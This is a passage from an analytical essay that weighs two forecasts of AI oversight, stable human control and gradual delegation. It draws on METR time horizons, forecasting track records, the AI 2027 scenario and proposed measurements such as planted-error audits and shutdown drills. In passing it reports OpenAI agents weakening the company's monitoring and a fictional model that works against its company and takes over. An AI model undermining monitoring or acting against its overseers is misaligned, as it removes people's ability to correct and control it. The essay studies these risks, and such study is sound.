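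An outsider could test parts of Microsoft's draft more easily than most of Anthropic's code, for example by checking whether an agent restarts after its stopping point. Anthropic's explanations may work better in situations that nobody foresaw. Written rules do not guarantee behaviour, however. Microsoft calls its draft a "north star" rather than a guarantee of how its models perform today. OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring while following routine instructions. Hennis sensibly advises buyers to treat Microsoft's code as evidence of what the company intends rather than as a control.

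Competition could also weaken the codes. If an agent leaves a task unfinished because of its code, the customer may switch to a rival's agent that finishes it. A law could stop companies from winning customers this way, but each code binds only the company that wrote it. Microsoft's draft applies only to its MAI family of models, so it doesn't cover the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts in its products.

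Both codes mainly address models that might resist people, but the delegation forecast does not require resistance. An executive could hand over one more decision every week to a perfectly obedient model. Microsoft's stopping points could slow this down by requiring someone to decide repeatedly whether the agent should continue. They would achieve little if customers set them months apart or renewed the authorisation without checking what the agent had done.

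## Forecasting records and measurements that would separate the two paths

Most statistics on AI would not show an executive gradually handing decisions to an obedient model. Forecasters mainly predict test scores, revenue and computing power. Their record on those is easy to check, but few have predicted who will make decisions.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In the method it introduced in 2025, a model with a time horizon of *h* succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t* with probability

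1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *b* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The probability is 50% when *t* equals *h*.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

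The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then really be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in only about four months.

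Models are weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this weakness lasts, human supervisors will have something to contribute, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. However, METR found that models are improving on such tasks too.

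Agents also do less in ordinary work than the horizons suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google, requiring 80% success instead of 50%. For the best models of 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The 26.7 hours was based on other benchmark scores, not METR's own tests, so part of the gap may be an error in the extrapolation.

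But OpenAI's published success rates support Naam's low figure. In October its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Fitting METR's curve to those two rates gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

None of these figures measures how much autonomy people give AI systems. METR gives a model a task and lets it work, so the result would be the same whether hospitals and banks allowed the model to do everything or nothing. If the trend continues, horizons will reach about 270 hours by late 2027. That alone would not favour either forecast, because both allow for rising capability.

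### How forecasts of AI progress have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with events. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

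Todd expected faster AI progress than most but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematics problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years.

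Forecasts of time horizons went out of date just as quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) says that in the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

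Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original prediction, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

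Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this if organisations adopt AI much more slowly than laboratories improve it. Of the forecasts Todd scored, the one closest to delegation concerns the share of work tasks that people do with AI's help. Most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But this share doesn't show how much people delegate, because a worker who asks a model to tidy a paragraph counts the same as one who lets it decide whom to hire.

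### How oversight fades in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and describes who makes the decisions. In mid-2025, AI assistants still ask their users to confirm purchases, while coding agents already make large code changes by themselves. By mid-2027, agents do most of OpenBrain's research. Most of its staff can no longer contribute usefully, and the best researchers wake each day to find that the agents have made a week's progress overnight.

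By September 2027, people cannot follow the newest model's work, so OpenBrain uses an older model to monitor it. The older model finds signs that the newer one is working against the company, and a small committee of executives and officials must decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee continues, the leaders come to trust a successor model and give it more and more authority, and it eventually exterminates humanity. In the other, the committee shuts the model down and builds more transparent ones, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

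The scenario ends in a takeover or a concentration of power, but its middle resembles the delegation forecast. The human researchers at OpenBrain lose influence because the agents no longer need their help, not because anyone decides to exclude them.

Two of the scenario's authors have compared it with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. If an event in the scenario comes *m* months after April 2025, then at a pace of *r* it should really come after

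*m*/*r*

months. At 65%, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75% it would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect it to come later than this simple calculation suggests, because they think growth in computing power and research staff will slow.

Their numerical grades cover benchmarks, revenue, company valuations, computing power and AI's effect on research speed. They assessed oversight only in writing, without a numerical grade, and found that people were indeed giving agents more autonomy. Since then, coding agents have largely stopped asking their users for approval. AI companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, as OpenBrain does. At OpenAI, however, people still chose the research topics in autumn 2026.

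Events have differed from the scenario in one way that favours stable oversight. In the scenario, a whistleblower tells the public about OpenBrain's misaligned model, whereas OpenAI itself disclosed many of its agents' failures, invited outsiders to test its monitoring, and paused some training.

### What both camps expected

In July 2025 the research centre CSET held a two-day workshop at which people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future but found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted an essay with Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. The co-authors all thought it would probably not arrive before 2029.

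A year later, some of their shared expectations look too cautious:

| Shared expectation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will not work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI | Overtaken where a computer can check the work: dozens of agents under one researcher proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days |
| AI will not independently discover new science by early 2029 | Overtaken in mathematics, where AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October |
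| Before strong AGI, AI will speed up AI research, but not dramatically | In doubt: METR found Anthropic's models improving at 1.9 times their historical rate |
| AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Stands |
| People will still do most jobs in early 2029 | Stands |
| Nobody has solved the alignment of current AI systems | Stands |

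The *AI 2027* co-authors "only barely" agreed with the expectations about early 2029. AI's mathematical discoveries therefore count somewhat more against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of capability. They are weaker evidence about control, because AI mostly solved problems that mathematicians had already posed and wanted solved.

The essay's co-authors all recommended against letting current AI systems autonomously control critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* group added that it might make sense to hand over important decisions later, once somebody had rigorously shown that the systems were aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expected controlling AI systems to remain work for people. The two camps may therefore disagree about whether people should eventually give up some control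 deliberately.

The co-authors ended by calling for measurements that would show early which future was coming, and said they were working on some together. They did not disagree about the next few years, which suggests that capability scores will not be enough to tell the two paths apart.

### Questions about who will decide

*The Future of Human Agency*, by Pew Research Center and Elon University, reports one of the few large surveys to ask about control, conducted before the release of ChatGPT. Between 29 June and 8 August 2022, 540 technologists, executives, researchers and activists responded to a question about whether, by 2035, AI-powered systems would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of these, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

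The respondents were not a random sample, so the narrow majority is weak evidence of expert opinion. The question is also about design, and a system can have a good override button that nobody uses. Paul Jones, a professor of information science, gave a similar example in his answer: people can change a search engine's default settings, but they don't. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University objected to the question. He expected people in 2035 to ask which humans are in control and whether those humans understand the systems they operate.

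Newer surveys focus far more on harm and capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters put the chance at 70% and the public at 35%. Such an event could happen under either forecast, since people firmly in charge of a system can still cause an accident with it.

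Two of the institute's questions come closer to control:

- *Decisions:* Will AI make people better or worse at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years? In the spring survey, 58.3% of experts expected people to get better, compared with 36.9% of the public. Another 39% of the public expected them to get worse.
- *Government restrictions:* When will the US, UK or EU restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds? The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030.

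The question about decisions concerns people's skill, and people could lose either that skill or the right to use it without losing the other. The question about restrictions concerns whether governments can still stop a company. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. The order therefore did not count against forecasters who gave a restriction a low probability, although a government had used the kind of power they were asked about.

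The forecasting website Metaculus has a series of questions based on *AI 2027*, covering AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. Such questions need answers that a judge can look up later, so they favour test scores and official announcements over gradual changes in who actually makes decisions inside a company. A better question would be whether auditors at ten large banks will find in 2030 that human reviewers catch more than half of planted errors.

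Official scenarios focus more on people's role but give no probabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes four levels of progress. If progress stalls, AI systems need detailed prompting and review. If it slows, people still define tasks clearly and review important decisions. If it continues, people give only general directions and limits. If it accelerates, systems pursue broad strategic goals that they can revise themselves. The scenarios link autonomy so closely to capability that they leave little room for a society that has very capable AI and chooses to restrict it.

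The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats how much autonomy people will grant AI and how capable AI will become as separate uncertainties. In two of its five scenarios, AI is equally capable and can do most of what a remote worker does. In "Augmented Growth", laws, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. In "Transformation Economy", economic incentives push people out, even though the AI systems are generally safe. The difference between these scenarios is close to the disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor on one side and Kulveit and colleagues on the other, so a forecasting panel could usefully estimate the probability of each scenario.

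### Why the end of per-action approval settles little

Evidence favours one forecast over another only if it was more likely under that forecast. In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × *P*(result if A is right) / *P*(result if B is right)

Suppose someone considers the stable-oversight and delegation forecasts equally likely. She expects per-action approval to decline under both, with a 95% chance that it disappears from most coding work if stable oversight is right and a 98% chance if delegation is right. If it disappears, her confidence in stable oversight should fall from 50% to about 49%.

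Now suppose she thinks reviewers in high-stakes work have a 70% chance of still catching most planted errors in 2030 if the stable oversight forecast is right, but only a 20% chance if the delegation forecast is right. If reviewers do catch most of the errors, her confidence in stable oversight should rise from 50% to 78%. These probabilities are invented, but the contrast does not depend on the exact numbers.

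When a firm stops asking people to approve its AI agents' commands, what it does instead matters more than the fact that it stopped. One firm might use the time saved to investigate a few suspicious cases and test its automated checker, while another might stop checking altogether. Both would report the same fall in approvals, and if their agents were equally reliable, they might have the same number of accidents for years.

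### Eight measurements

The following would separate the forecasts better. Five of the eight have no regular measurement at all.

| Measurement | Latest value | Stable oversight predicts | Delegation predicts | What would count against each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions that nobody could stop in time** | No regular measurement; people had some involvement in at most 73% of agent actions in Anthropic's study | Few where serious harm is possible | A growing share, including serious ones | *Stable oversight:* a steady rise in serious cases. *Delegation:* few such cases even after agents do most of the work |
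| **Planted errors that people catch** | 13.6% in Anthropic's trial of coding approvals | High where firms rely on people | Falling as AI improves | *Stable oversight:* low rates among trained reviewers in high-stakes work. *Delegation:* high rates that last for years |
| **Delegations that people reverse after a serious failure** | No regular measurement; California stopped Cruise, while Amazon called its new checks temporary | Most, until someone fixes the fault | Few, or only briefly | *Stable oversight:* firms keep delegating after repeated failures. *Delegation:* lasting reversals that cost firms money |
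| **Time needed to switch a system off without serious loss** | No regular measurement | Short enough to make the threat credible | Longer each year | *Stable oversight:* essential services that could not manage without AI for years. *Delegation:* regular, successful shutdowns |
| **Irreversible actions by agents** | About 0.8% in Anthropic's study | Rare, with careful human approval | More common, with little approval | *Stable oversight:* growth without human review. *Delegation:* people keep deciding these cases as agents spread |
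| **Jobs that consist mainly of controlling AI** | No regular measurement | A large and growing share | Growth at first, then decline | *Stable oversight:* decline while AI does more work. *Delegation:* lasting growth in jobs with real power to overrule AI |
| **Share of losses that falls on the firm using AI** | No regular measurement | Rising through liability and insurance | Low, with customers and outsiders paying | *Stable oversight:* firms keep passing on most losses. *Delegation:* firms pay and improve their checks as a result |
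| **People's ability to do the task without AI** | Few studies; Polish doctors found growths in fewer unaided colonoscopies after their clinics adopted AI | Steady, thanks to practice | Declining until nobody can take over | *Stable oversight:* decline in critical jobs despite training. *Delegation:* staff who can still take over after years of using AI |

A count of the people who supervise software would be misleading without a measure of what share of its errors they catch. A labour survey would have counted the Cigna doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a claim as people who supervise software. Researchers could survey workers about how often they overruled a system in the past month and what happened when they did. Auditors could then plant errors at a sample of the same workplaces and record how many the workers catch.

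An auditor would need to plant about 290 errors in each period to have a four-in-five chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. A large bank could manage that easily, and a regulator could combine results from many small clinics that could not manage it alone.

The percentage of actions that are irreversible can also fall while their number grows. In Anthropic's study, 0.8% of nearly a million actions were irreversible, or about 8,000. If agents took ten times as many actions and the share halved, there would be about 40,000. The number of irreversible actions that people properly reviewed would be more informative than either the percentage or the total.

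The time needed to switch a system off is the most neglected of these measurements and probably the most important for the delegation forecast, which holds only if the loss of control becomes irreversible. A firm could measure it by turning the system off in one branch for a day, having the staff do the work, and recording how much they finished and how many mistakes they made. If the branch coped, the firm could try a week. A planned drill like this would be easier than a real emergency, in which every branch might lose the system at once, so it would give a lower limit on the true time.

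Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast spans decades, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep earning well until shortly before they lose their influence. A single year of good or bad catch rates would therefore refute neither forecast. Several years of results from the same organisations would be much stronger evidence, especially if those organisations had greatly increased their use of agents over that time.

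Most of the data belongs to companies that may not want to share it. When METR studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic, the company could redact anything that was not public. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Auditors of human oversight could work on similar terms, since a bank could publish its reviewers' catch rate without revealing how its models work. Naam wants AI companies to compete on openness and thinks OpenAI has set the standard, but even OpenAI's figures mostly show how much its agents can do without help, not how often its staff would notice if the agents did poor work.
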